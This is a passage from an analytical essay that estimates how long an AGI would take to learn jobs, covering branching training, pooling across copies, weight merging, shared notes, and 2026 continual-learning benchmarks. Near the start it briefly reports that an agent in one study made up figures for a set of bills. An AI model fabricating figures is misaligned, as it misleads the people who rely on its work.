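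Even a fair comparison of pretraining with childhood would be little help in estimating how long an AGI takes to learn a new job. Pretraining happens once and covers thousands of subjects. An AGI that starts work at the accountant's firm already has it, just as the human trainee already has her schooling. If a forecaster set e to 200 in the conversion formula example, where the job takes 0.68 years at an e of 1, the answer would be 136 years. Most of that time would be spent relearning what pretraining had already covered, such as English and chemistry.

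The important number is how many examples the trained system needs of the unfamiliar part of the job, and the evidence on this from 2025 and 2026 is thin. One example can be enough when the system lacks only a procedure. In Wang and colleagues' study, an agent made up figures for a set of bills until it had a record of a person doing the task. Byrnes says that a person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot improves rapidly within a few hours. Researchers could measure e for one skill with the robot benchmark from Artificial Analysis if they gave people the same robot and counted the attempts that people and models needed to reach the same score.

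The tripling in algorithmic progress that Alexander reports can't replace such a test. It measures the computation needed for a given result, which a developer can reduce by calculating more efficiently, without using fewer examples. Nothing here rules out an e of 0.1 or 10 for a job. The value may well be low for learning the tax code and high for judging which clients are hiding something.

### Paying for one more job

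All the large totals in this section are for training a general learner from nothing. The learning time of an occupation should include only what that occupation adds. At an e of 1, the 8,000 hours of an accountant's training are about 3% of the 10⁹ seconds in the lifetime anchor:

| | Brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second | Brain at 10²¹ operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| General learner, trained once | 2.8 hours | 317 years |
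| Accountancy, added afterwards | 5 minutes | 9 years |

At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use, training the general learner costs about $700,000 on the low estimate and $700 billion on the high one. Training it in accountancy adds $20,000 or $20 billion. They point out that people in even a mid-sized profession work hundreds of millions of hours a year in total, so a developer could spread the cost over all those hours. If the profession works 500 million hours a year, recovering $20 billion in the first year would add $40 to each hour, which is above their limit of $25. Recovering it over several years would bring the hourly cost below that limit.

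If one copy has the whole machine to itself, these figures can supply the speed-up, s, in the conversion formula. A machine with 10²⁰ operations per second runs a brain-like learner at 100,000 times human speed on the low estimate and at a tenth of human speed on the high one. If 30% of the accountant's training is waiting, the remaining 5,600 hours take three and a half minutes on the low estimate or 6.4 years on the high one. The waiting takes 0.4 years in both cases, with three-fold pooling as before. Learning the job therefore takes nearly seven years on the high estimate, and a faster computer would shorten that a great deal. On the low estimate it takes about five months, nearly all of which the AGI spends waiting for clients and colleagues.

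## Going from one occupation to all of them

Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index covers 894 occupations. A developer who can copy an AGI has no reason to have it learn them one after another. If the copies learn in parallel, learning all the jobs takes as long as learning the slowest one, which is longer than the average learning time. Adding up the learning times gives a far longer estimate than this. At the 0.68 years accountancy took in the conversion example, the total would be about 600 years.

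### A shared stage and its branches

Many occupations draw on the same general skills, such as using a spreadsheet or working out what a manager actually wants. A developer could teach these once and then branch copies off into different occupations, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested doing at high-school level. With enough hardware to run every copy at once:

calendar time for all jobs = shared stage + longest branch

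Suppose the shared stage takes one year and the branches take between one month and three years, in these invented proportions:

| Length of branch | Share of jobs | Share learned so far | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 20% | 13 months |
| 3 months | 30% | 50% | 15 months |
| 6 months | 25% | 75% | 18 months |
| 1 year | 20% | 95% | 24 months |
| 3 years | 5% | 100% | 48 months |

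The copies learn 95% of jobs in two years and need another two years to learn the rest. The average branch takes 6.8 months, so a forecaster who added that average to the shared stage would estimate 19 months, but a quarter of the jobs would still be unfinished by then. A forecaster who added up the 900 branches, as if they were learned one after another, would estimate 510 years.

The extra time needed to go from 95% to 100% of jobs depends on how many jobs are slow to learn. If branch lengths were spread evenly between one month and three years, reaching 95% would take about 46 months and reaching 100% would take 48. A definition of AGI that requires only 95% of jobs may therefore leave out half of the time needed to learn them all, or almost none of it.

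A longer shared stage can delay most jobs even if the last one is learned sooner. Suppose six more months of general training would shorten every branch by a third. The last job would be learned after 42 months instead of 48, but the 95% mark would move from 24 months to 26, and the first jobs from 13 months to nearly 19. A company that needed revenue would probably branch early.

Without enough hardware to run all 900 branches at once, some would have to wait. The branches add up to 6,120 months of learning, so a developer who could run only 90 at a time would need at least 68 months after the shared stage. Finishing them within three years would require running at least 170 at a time. The same arithmetic applies to any other limited resource the branches need, such as robots or experts to mark their work.

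### One model for every job

Nine hundred separate specialists would cover every job without sharing anything, but sharing could shorten the branches. Copies in the same occupation could spare one another some of the waiting (the pooling gain, p), and lessons from one occupation might help in another.

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that once models can learn on the job, they will combine what all their copies have learned, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". He thought this might amount to a takeoff by itself. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he passed on Beren Millidge's suggestion for how the learning might be combined. Specialised agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches.

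The claim is about future systems, since Patel's main complaint about current ones is that they don't improve with experience as people do. But researchers have tried several ways of sharing what copies learn, and each has difficulties.

### Retraining on pooled experience

The most direct way is to collect records of what every copy did and train a shared model on them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 robots learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. The starting model, which people had trained by demonstration and correction, succeeded 79.2% of the time. The robots then practised by themselves, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table. The shared model learned from the successes, concentrating on moments in them that resembled the run-up to a failure.

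Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet. Sixteen robots raised the success rate to 86.7%, and 96 raised it to 98.3%, with about an eighth as many failures. With only eight robots, the model ended up worse than it started, possibly because they hadn't collected enough successes to cover the ways the task could go wrong. These results don't give a value for p, because p compares the time needed to reach a fixed standard, and the researchers instead fixed the practice time and measured success. Pooling also still required human operators, who had to judge the results and reset the scenes as the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one day.

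Once copies have specialised, a developer can also train a single model to imitate them, a process called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained specialists separately in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used more than ten of them to teach one model. This is a small-scale version of the branching plan, although a model that specialises in mathematics is still far from being a trained actuary.

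Distillation seems to pass on the skills that specialists practised better than their ability to go beyond them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, taught a small language model this way. On tasks like those in its training, the student reached 96% to 103% of its teachers' scores. On harder mathematics than it had trained on, it did 2% to 16% worse than before distillation. On tasks that combined two separately taught skills, it scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. One student improved at programming and at handling long documents, but not at long programming tasks. Difficulty combining skills would matter at work, where an accountant may have to read a contract, work out the tax and reassure a client within the same hour. These weaknesses may not be permanent, since the students no longer got worse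 at the harder mathematics when they had both better teachers and broader data.

The time between training rounds can also limit how quickly copies share what they learn. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a co-author of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, expected developers to add a round of training on workplace data every week and eventually every day. On a weekly schedule, a lesson that one copy learns on Monday may not reach the others until the following week, however many copies there are.

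The legal difficulty is confidentiality, because the records, which would include tax returns and emails, have to leave the workplace.

### Merging weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If several copies start with the same weights and learn different jobs, a developer can average their changes, which takes very little computing. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine fields, including algebra, chemistry and programming. They measured how well the merged models predicted text across the fields. The remaining improvement shrank roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of specialists merged. If that held exactly, merging five specialists would achieve 80% of the total improvement possible over a single specialist, and the next 95 would add another 19%. This is discouraging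 for merging specialists in 900 occupations, though the researchers never merged more than nine at once.

Specialists also interfere with one another when they are merged, because training a model for one task changes its answers on others too, according to *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026). In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a measure of this interference rose about 250-fold between two merged tasks and six. The average drop in score was 0.056 with two tasks, 0.032 with four and 0.120 with six. The drop didn't grow steadily, perhaps because some of the interference cancelled out.

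The five specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) could be merged by averaging their weights because they came from the same base model and so had the same architecture and vocabulary. A developer couldn't do this with two rival companies' models. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) adds that specialists merge well largely because they share much of their training, and that overtraining them makes them merge worse. If this applies to whole occupations, the three-year branches could be the hardest to merge.

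Merging can get around part of the legal difficulty. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each owner of private data trains a copy of the same public model on it, and the developer combines the trained copies without seeing the data. With seven simulated private collections and one public one, the combined model averaged 47.8 on a set of tests, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data without restrictions and with twice the computing. But a firm that hands over trained weights may still be giving away what it learned from its files, so the arrangement could satisfy a client who cares about privacy without protecting the firm's methods.

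### Sharing notes

Copies can also write down what they learn for others to look up, without changing their weights. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents with a shared memory answered 50 questions each and reached a success rate that a single agent needed 500 questions to match. That is a tenfold gain from ten copies, but on short questions with quick answers. Different models can also share notes. *EpiCon* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.2 points across eleven benchmarks when a model used a memory bank built by another model, although some tasks did not benefit.

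A large store of experience doesn't help an agent much if it can use only a little of it at a time. *EnvPilot* (2026) gave a software-setup agent between zero and twenty records of earlier attempts. Results were best overall with ten records and levelled off or got worse with fifteen or twenty, partly because the agent struggled to find the relevant record among many similar ones.

Patel's objection is about tacit skill. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a pupil play once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next pupil to read before trying. However good the instructions became, no pupil would learn to play. Written notes do have one advantage for firms, because a person can read them and remove a client's name before they leave the firm. But some lessons are about the client. A note such as "the builder puts household bills through the company"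 is little use to anyone once the reference to the builder is removed.

### The first thousand copies and the next

Patel doubts that pooling would keep paying off as the number of copies grew. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job, he wrote in December 2025, and the next thousand less. He questioned whether the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies. In the notation used here:

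p = N^a

The formula N^a gives the factor by which N copies cut the serial time, where a measures how well the copies pool what they learn. Christiano's claim that 10,000 copies could cut the serial time at least tenfold implies that a is at least 0.25, because 10,000^0.25 = 10. If a is exactly 0.25, a hundredfold cut would require 100 million copies.

| a | Gain from 10,000 copies | Copies needed for a hundredfold gain |
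|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 464 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |

In the conversion example, a single copy spends 1.2 years, or 438 days, waiting for clients and colleagues. If *a* is 0.25, using a thousand copies cuts the wait to 78 days, and adding another thousand cuts it to 66. Ten thousand copies reduce it to 44 days and 100 million reduce it to four, so the last 99,990,000 copies save about 39 days.

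Small experiments suggest a higher a. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents worked out how to make a robot prepare toast. Two Codex agents (Codex is OpenAI's programming agent) took 9.2 hours to reach the score that one agent reached in 14.2, which implies an a of about 0.63. The ten agents that shared a memory had an a of about 1. If 0.63 held for 10,000 copies, they would learn over three hundred times faster than one, but a test of two agents on one task is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

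Larger teams also spend more of their time coordinating. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. The share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight, and the amount of code the teams wrote grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. That exponent measures output, not learning, and it understates the effect of adding agents because N leaves out the chief executive.

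Using a single exponent a for a whole job also hides large differences between parts of the job. Suppose one client in 100,000 gets into a certain kind of tax dispute each year. A copy with 100 clients would see one such dispute every thousand years on average, while a thousand copies would see one a year between them, and ten thousand would see ten. The exponent is close to 1 for rare events like these, but zero for the accountant's four quarterly estimates, each of which corrects the last.

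*The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to be cautious about replacing rounds with copies. It considers agents that explore an unknown environment in parallel and combine their findings after each round. If there are at least as many rounds as steps in the task, a manageable number of agents is enough. With fewer rounds, the number needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to A^((H − 1)/ρ)/ρ, where A is the number of choices at each step, H is here the number of steps and ρ is the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, a task with 101 steps and two choices at each requires about 100 agents with ten rounds, about 200,000 with five, and more than 500 trillion with two. A trained AGI should need far fewer copies because it would start with far more knowledge than these agents, but no fixed value of a can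 describe a curve like this one.

### Learning one field at a time

In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones predicts a "slow grind" in which AI masters fields of expertise one by one. He argues that language models became good at many things at once because their training text covered many fields. Training to be a plumber, by contrast, has little in common with training to be an actuary, and reinforcement learning needs data about the particular task. He asks whether the tacit skills of a good lawyer would help an AI become a good doctor, or whether a town planner from Leeds would know how to plan for Bristol. People spend years specialising because their skills don't transfer easily, and he thinks we should probably expect the same of AI. He calls the capable learner "cognitive AGI" and the trained worker "economic AGI".

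Hugh-Jones may well be right about transfer, but it doesn't follow that an AGI would have to learn jobs "one by one". Suppose nothing transfers, so every copy in the example has to spend the shared year learning the basics for itself. The dates in the table stay the same because the copies can do this at the same time, but the developer pays for 900 years of basic training instead of one. Poor transfer mostly raises the cost, and it forces jobs to be learned in sequence only when the developer runs short of something. Hugh-Jones identifies one such shortage, since tasks with right and wrong answers are rare and expensive to create.

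Human specialisation is also weaker evidence of poor transfer between occupations than it seems. H already includes the years people spend specialising, so a forecaster who adds a further delay for poor transfer may be counting the same difficulty twice. People also have only one working life, so they would have a reason to specialise even if skills transferred quite well.

Replying to Patel's June essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he expected developers to make up for inefficient learning with many practice environments, far more data than any person sees, and the ability to learn something once and deploy it many times. He also thought that weaknesses other than poor learning on the job, such as being easily confused, held AI back on most useful tasks in 2025. If so, fixing such a weakness could improve performance in many occupations at once.

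*The shape of AGI*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, gives another reason to expect gradual progress. A job needs many skills, and even if each one arrives suddenly, their average rises smoothly. A commenter objected that some skills, such as using tools, speed up the others. But the time needed to learn a job depends less on this average than on when the last essential skill arrives. If a job needs twenty skills and each has an independent 95% chance of being ready within a year, the chance that all twenty are ready by then is only 36%.

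### Starting again at every workplace

Hugh-Jones also asks about a trader who moves between two hedge funds with different approaches. The trader changes firms but not occupations, so the forecaster has to separate what the AGI learns once from what it learns again at each workplace. Suppose accountancy takes eight months to learn and each firm's systems, clients and habits take one more. If 100,000 firms each let in a copy on the same day, as soon as the AGI has learned accountancy, it can do the job at all of them after nine months. But the copies spend a combined 100,000 months learning about individual firms, 12,500 times as long as one copy spent on accountancy. They also have to repeat some of that learning whenever a firm changes its software or takes on new clients.

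Patel expects this part to be easy for a real AGI, which could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and take over the skills of the AI workers already there. This is plausible for anything the company has written down. The copies would have to learn the rest by watching or asking people, and at a firm with five partners, a thousand copies would have to share those five partners' time.

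Firms also have reasons not to share what the copies learn. *Lab vs. Life* sets out the views of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who point out that much economically valuable knowledge is a trade secret and that much of what organisations know is unwritten. A hedge fund would probably forbid a shared model from passing its trading method to rivals, because it would lose any advantage the method gave it. Such restrictions would limit pooling most for the most valuable knowledge.

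The power law gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy slows learning. Suppose 10,000 copies work for 100 rival firms that share nothing, so each firm can pool the experience of only 100 copies. If a is 0.25, p falls from 10 to 3.2, and the wait in the accountant's example rises from 44 days to 139. If a is 0.5, p falls from 100 to 10, so secrecy slows learning by a larger factor when copies are better at pooling.

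Unwritten practice may eventually be written down. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts find it worthwhile to turn their tacit knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them. This would give an AGI much more to learn from. But Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the data to be proprietary, so the owners' rivals could still be unable to use it.

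## Checking the estimate against AI systems at work today

Nobody can yet time an AGI learning accountancy, but researchers can test whether a current AI system improves over a series of related tasks. Several groups published such experiments in 2026. Their results are relevant mostly to the experience multiplier, e, which forecasters would otherwise largely have to guess.

### Where an AI system keeps what it learns

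*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes an AI agent as having two parts that experience can change: the model's weights and whatever the software around the model stores, such as notes and reusable procedures. Engineers call that software the harness.

Suppose a reviewer at our accountant's firm tells an AI agent that one partner wants a phone call before any letter goes out. The lesson could end up in any of these places:

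| Method | What persists | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | The full exchange, until the session ends or the window fills up | At once |
| Saved notes | Whatever the agent or a person chose to write down | As soon as the agent next reads the notes |
| Retrieval | A store of records, of which the model sees only what a search returns | Once the record is in the store |
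| Fine-tuning | A change in the weights | After a training run |
| Reinforcement learning in task environments | A change in the weights, usually in every copy of the next model | After developers have built the environment and trained the model |

In his 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes writing with a language model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. Once he had rewritten a paragraph himself and added it to the model's context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), the model could make good suggestions for the next one. By the end of the session, it had lost this understanding of his style.

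One commenter on the essay replied that this is already continual learning, and that a person's whole career could be treated as one long session. The commenter thought a software engineer's career would need about a million times more text than a million-token window holds, and that current models gain little after the first few examples anyway. A million times looks much too high for text alone. A trainee accountant who only read for 8,000 hours, at three or four words a second, would read about 100 million words, which is too much for one such window but would fill only about 130.

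Notes last longer but lose detail. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, replaces a long session with a summary when the context window fills up. Patel found that it then often undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. With retrieval, the firm can keep every record, but the agent still has to search for the right one, and it might write the letter without looking up the partner's preferences.

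Fine-tuning puts the lesson into the weights, so the model doesn't have to look it up. But training on new material can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier, a problem researchers showed in 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but developers mostly do it before release. A customer therefore gets the skill all at once with a new model, and has no easy way to add the partner's phone call to it.

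Researchers also combine these methods. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) distinguishes systems such as SkillRL, which train the model's weights while building a store of experience, from systems such as ReasoningBank, which change only the store. The experiments below all leave the weights fixed, so they test what an agent can learn from its context, notes and records.

### Patel's case and the replies to it

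Patel's argument began with his own podcast, for which he had spent perhaps over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, self-contained language tasks, which ought to suit them, but it bothered him more that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what worked with the audience, and he could not give a model the same kind of feedback. He therefore still hired a person, even for transcripts that a model could technically rewrite. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

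*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds evidence from what AI companies spend on teaching models particular skills before release. Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who points out that companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts billions of dollars for questions, sample answers and worked reasoning. Millidge takes this as a sign that the models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have. Patel sees the same shortcoming in robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots remotely with very little training, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes.

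Patel considers two other explanations for the spending. Companies might be training models to automate AI research, expecting the automated researchers to solve learning. But companies are also paying to teach models a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides, which an AI researcher doesn't need. Or it might be cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every customer teach it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate how many of the skills in a job are specific to a company.

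The second explanation is stronger than he allows. If 100,000 firms would each spend a month teaching a copy to use Excel, a developer should teach it centrally even if copies learn only as fast as people do. The spending suggests companies don't expect customers' copies to pick up these skills easily in the next year or two, but it is compatible with an e of either 1 or 100.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, answered the June essay point by point. If a few paragraphs in Patel's style are enough to improve the model's suggestions, he argued, Patel could start every session with a curated set of examples. If a summary loses the reason for an improvement, the programmer could write the reason into the code for the model to read, though Mowshowitz didn't know whether this worked yet. He also thought Patel was comparing a small investment in AI with a very large one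 in people. Many employees take years to bring in more than they cost, and an American doctor needs college, medical school and a subsidised residency. Few companies have spent anything like that on teaching a single AI worker.

These remedies could make an AI system much more useful, but a person does much of the learning, because somebody has to notice what matters in Patel's edits and choose examples that show it. That person's time counts toward the waiting share, w, in the conversion formula.

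Greenblatt, who also replied to the essay, thought current models fall short in degree, not in kind. He suggested that people mostly learn on the job by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work the same way. In his view, models were worse at this because they could not judge their own work reliably enough to train on those judgments, and because they learned less from each example. The second weakness amounts to a high e. He also thought fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably fix the models' trouble with Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

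The replies differed most over dates. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job on site as easily and quickly as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, gave even odds by the end of 2028, mainly because he expected automated AI research to speed up the necessary discoveries. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought AI's difficulty learning on the job was the sort of limitation that lasts until someone finds a trick to remove it, as happened when developers trained models to reason step by step.

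Patel predicted in December 2025 that some laboratory would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. The laboratories' products have since moved a little in that direction. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning ability in five tiers, from following fixed rules about what to remember to choosing one's own research problems. It puts Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex on the lowest tier because they save memories and skills through predefined procedures. They also show signs of the second tier, because they can choose some of what to keep. An AGI as defined here would probably need to reach at least the third tier, where a system can adapt to an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure for it.

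### Measuring the gain from experience

A high score late in a series of tasks doesn't prove that a system has learned anything, because it might have scored just as well at the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its history and once starting afresh every time. They measured the difference as a share of the room for improvement:

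normalised gain = (average score with history − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

If a system averages 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, the gain is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six fields, and experts checked that each contained something a system could learn from experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers where the prices are stored needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong, much as some of our accountant's knowledge would if the firm replaced its software.

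The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, which gained 25.4%. More elaborate memory often did worse:

| How the system kept its experience | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Retrieval of extracted facts (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| The model's own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |

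The gains also varied by subject. The best system improved at sales forecasting by the third problem and stayed better, but it gained very little at poker, programming in an unfamiliar codebase or analysing disease studies. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. Asawa and colleagues didn't time any people on the tasks, so we can't convert a gain of 25.4% into a value of e, because a human analyst could have captured, for example, 20% or 80% of the possible improvement.

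### Agents and students on the same games

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on 20 text-based games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. A model is unlikely to have learned such rules in training. In each of three trials, agents started from nothing and played each game five times, or ten if it was hard. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface.

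The table gives some of the scores, which run roughly from 0 to 100. The last column shows 20 points divided by the average gain per attempt.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain per attempt | Attempts to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 | 2.7 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 | 3.0 |
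| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 | 10.9 |

The best student reached a higher peak score than any agent, but the strongest agents had higher averages and improved about as fast as the leading students. The comparison favors the students because Li and colleagues selected those with the highest scores. A typical student would presumably have done worse.

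The harness made a large difference. Opus 5 gained 5.13 points per attempt in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 6.59 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex. A measured e therefore describes a model together with its software, and a software update could change it even if the model did not improve.

Keeping the original records again worked well. The model Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points between its early and late attempts when it could read complete records of earlier games, but by only 0.3 points when it could not, which suggests that nearly all of the improvement came from experience. Methods that condensed the records into lessons helped it less. In a game about making gems, one such method turned a single failure into a rule against many other combinations, one of which would have worked.

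When the game stayed the same, agents also tended to repeat themselves more than people did from one attempt to the next. After a bad attempt, the three best students set a new personal record on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The agents' consistency helped in games that needed long sequences of actions or exact calculation, but hurt when they could only score higher by giving up a strategy that partly worked.

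No two tax returns are quite the same, so it matters whether an agent can apply an old lesson to a new case. In half of the games, the characters or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. The researchers also ran these games without the changes, as a control. With the changes, Claude Sonnet 5's gain per attempt fell by more than half, from 4.90 to 2.23. Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max's didn't fall at all. Some weaker agents had remembered the position of a successful choice on a menu and kept choosing that position after the menu changed.

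### Repeating office work

*Continual Learning Exam* is much closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of assignments for 89 roles. Each series has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one series, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, uses the comparison to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the repair, supports a security review, and finally writes a notice to customers.

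Agents went through all 120 series in order. They kept their notes and skills, but their weights were fixed. In one run they could submit work once per level, and in another they got feedback after a failure and could try again. Feedback and a retry raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. The best combination, Opus 5 in Claude Code, went from 42.2% to 47.7%.

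Getting feedback and trying again is part of learning a job, but this comparison can't measure how much the agents carried over to later work, because a second attempt might help even an agent that forgets everything afterwards. The benchmark's creators say that separating the two effects would take another run, with the agent's memory reset to its starting state before each series.

The results by level don't show whether the agent was learning either. With feedback, Opus 5 in Claude Code passed the first level in 103 of the 120 series, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. Of the series that reached each later level, it passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. These rates didn't fall overall, even though the later levels have longer checklists. Learning could explain this, but so could the fact that the agent had already failed in the series it found hardest.

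The absolute scores may be too low. A submission passes only if it meets every item on its checklist, which has 27 items on average, and the AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of items. If the grader's errors were independent, it would agree with people on all 27 items only about 42% of the time. Its errors probably cluster in a few difficult submissions, which would make full agreement more common, but the 47.7% score still isn't a reliable measure of how much of this work the agent could do.

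An earlier experiment found no overall improvement with experience. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, simulated an office intern who had to attend meetings, audit transactions and find information that colleagues hadn't volunteered. Agents did a set of tasks on the first day, received feedback, and did the same kinds of task with new details on the second. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both did worse on easy tasks and slightly better on hard ones. Notes about the first day's mistakes were often irrelevant on the second, when the agent made different ones. These models were already old in January 2026, so the result tells us little about current agents. However, a human trainee's notes can mislead in the same way.

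### How much the workplace adds

The same simulation gives some idea of how much a knowledgeable colleague could help. On a selection of hard tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.24 on its own and 0.83 when people gave it hints. Reflecting on its own experience had raised its score by only 0.04. But Fu and colleagues designed the hints to simplify planning, so part of the improvement came from being told how to approach the task. Facts about the workplace alone might have helped less.

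The nearest evidence in this debate about how long people take is anecdotal. A commenter on Patel's essay who builds AI systems wrote that a departing designer had taken with him more than 1,000 hours of conversations and unwritten knowledge about his team. The commenter expected the designer's replacement to need six to twelve months to become as productive, and said that experienced salespeople often need one to two years at a new company. Some of that time surely goes on building relationships or waiting for long sales to close. But these people already know their occupation, so if the figures are even roughly right, the month per firm in the earlier example of 100,000 accountancy firms could be far too short for jobs that depend heavily on customers and colleagues.

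These experiments with agents are all simulations, covering at most a few dozen related problems or a few days of pretend work. A firm could run a better test by giving an agent a year of the firm's own files in the order they arrived, and comparing its work with that of an identical agent that retained nothing from earlier files.

### Gains that come from a new model

Such a comparison would have to use the same model throughout, because new models improve whether or not anyone teaches them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly they improve. The group, MIT FutureTech, wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text and had 41 language models do them. People with relevant experience then judged whether a manager would accept the results without edits.

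The best models of mid-2024 succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70%. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across tasks of different lengths. If the trend continued, models would succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this a fast scenario because growth in computing could slow.

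Later models did better because their developers had trained them differently, on more data or with more computation, not because the models had gained experience on the job. Each prompt contained all the information needed for its task, and no model built up knowledge of a workplace from one task to the next.

The distinction affects how an employer should interpret its own results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accountancy firm's AI produces acceptable work 60% of the time in January and 75% in December, and that the firm switched to a newer model in between. If the firm's tasks resemble those in the survey, the new model might account for 8 to 10 of the 15 points. Experience, better instructions and easier work would together account for the other 5 to 7. A forecaster who credited all 15 to experience would overestimate how fast the AI learned by a factor of two or three.

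The survey also leaves out most firm-specific knowledge by design, because the prompt supplied whatever facts the task needed. It therefore measures how well models work when given those facts, whereas a new employee spends much of the first year learning them.

### Why a long time horizon doesn't mean fast learning

METR's time horizon also measures gains between models. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The scale is based on how long tasks take skilled people who already know how to do the work, so the 16 hours don't include the years they spent learning it. The figure also doesn't measure anything the model retains from one task to the next.

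Scores on the learning benchmarks confirm that doing well and improving quickly are different abilities. In Li and colleagues' games, Qwen 3.8 Max had the fourth-highest best score among the models in OpenCode, but it improved the most with practice. On Asawa and colleagues' tasks, Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% from its history, while the newer Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%.

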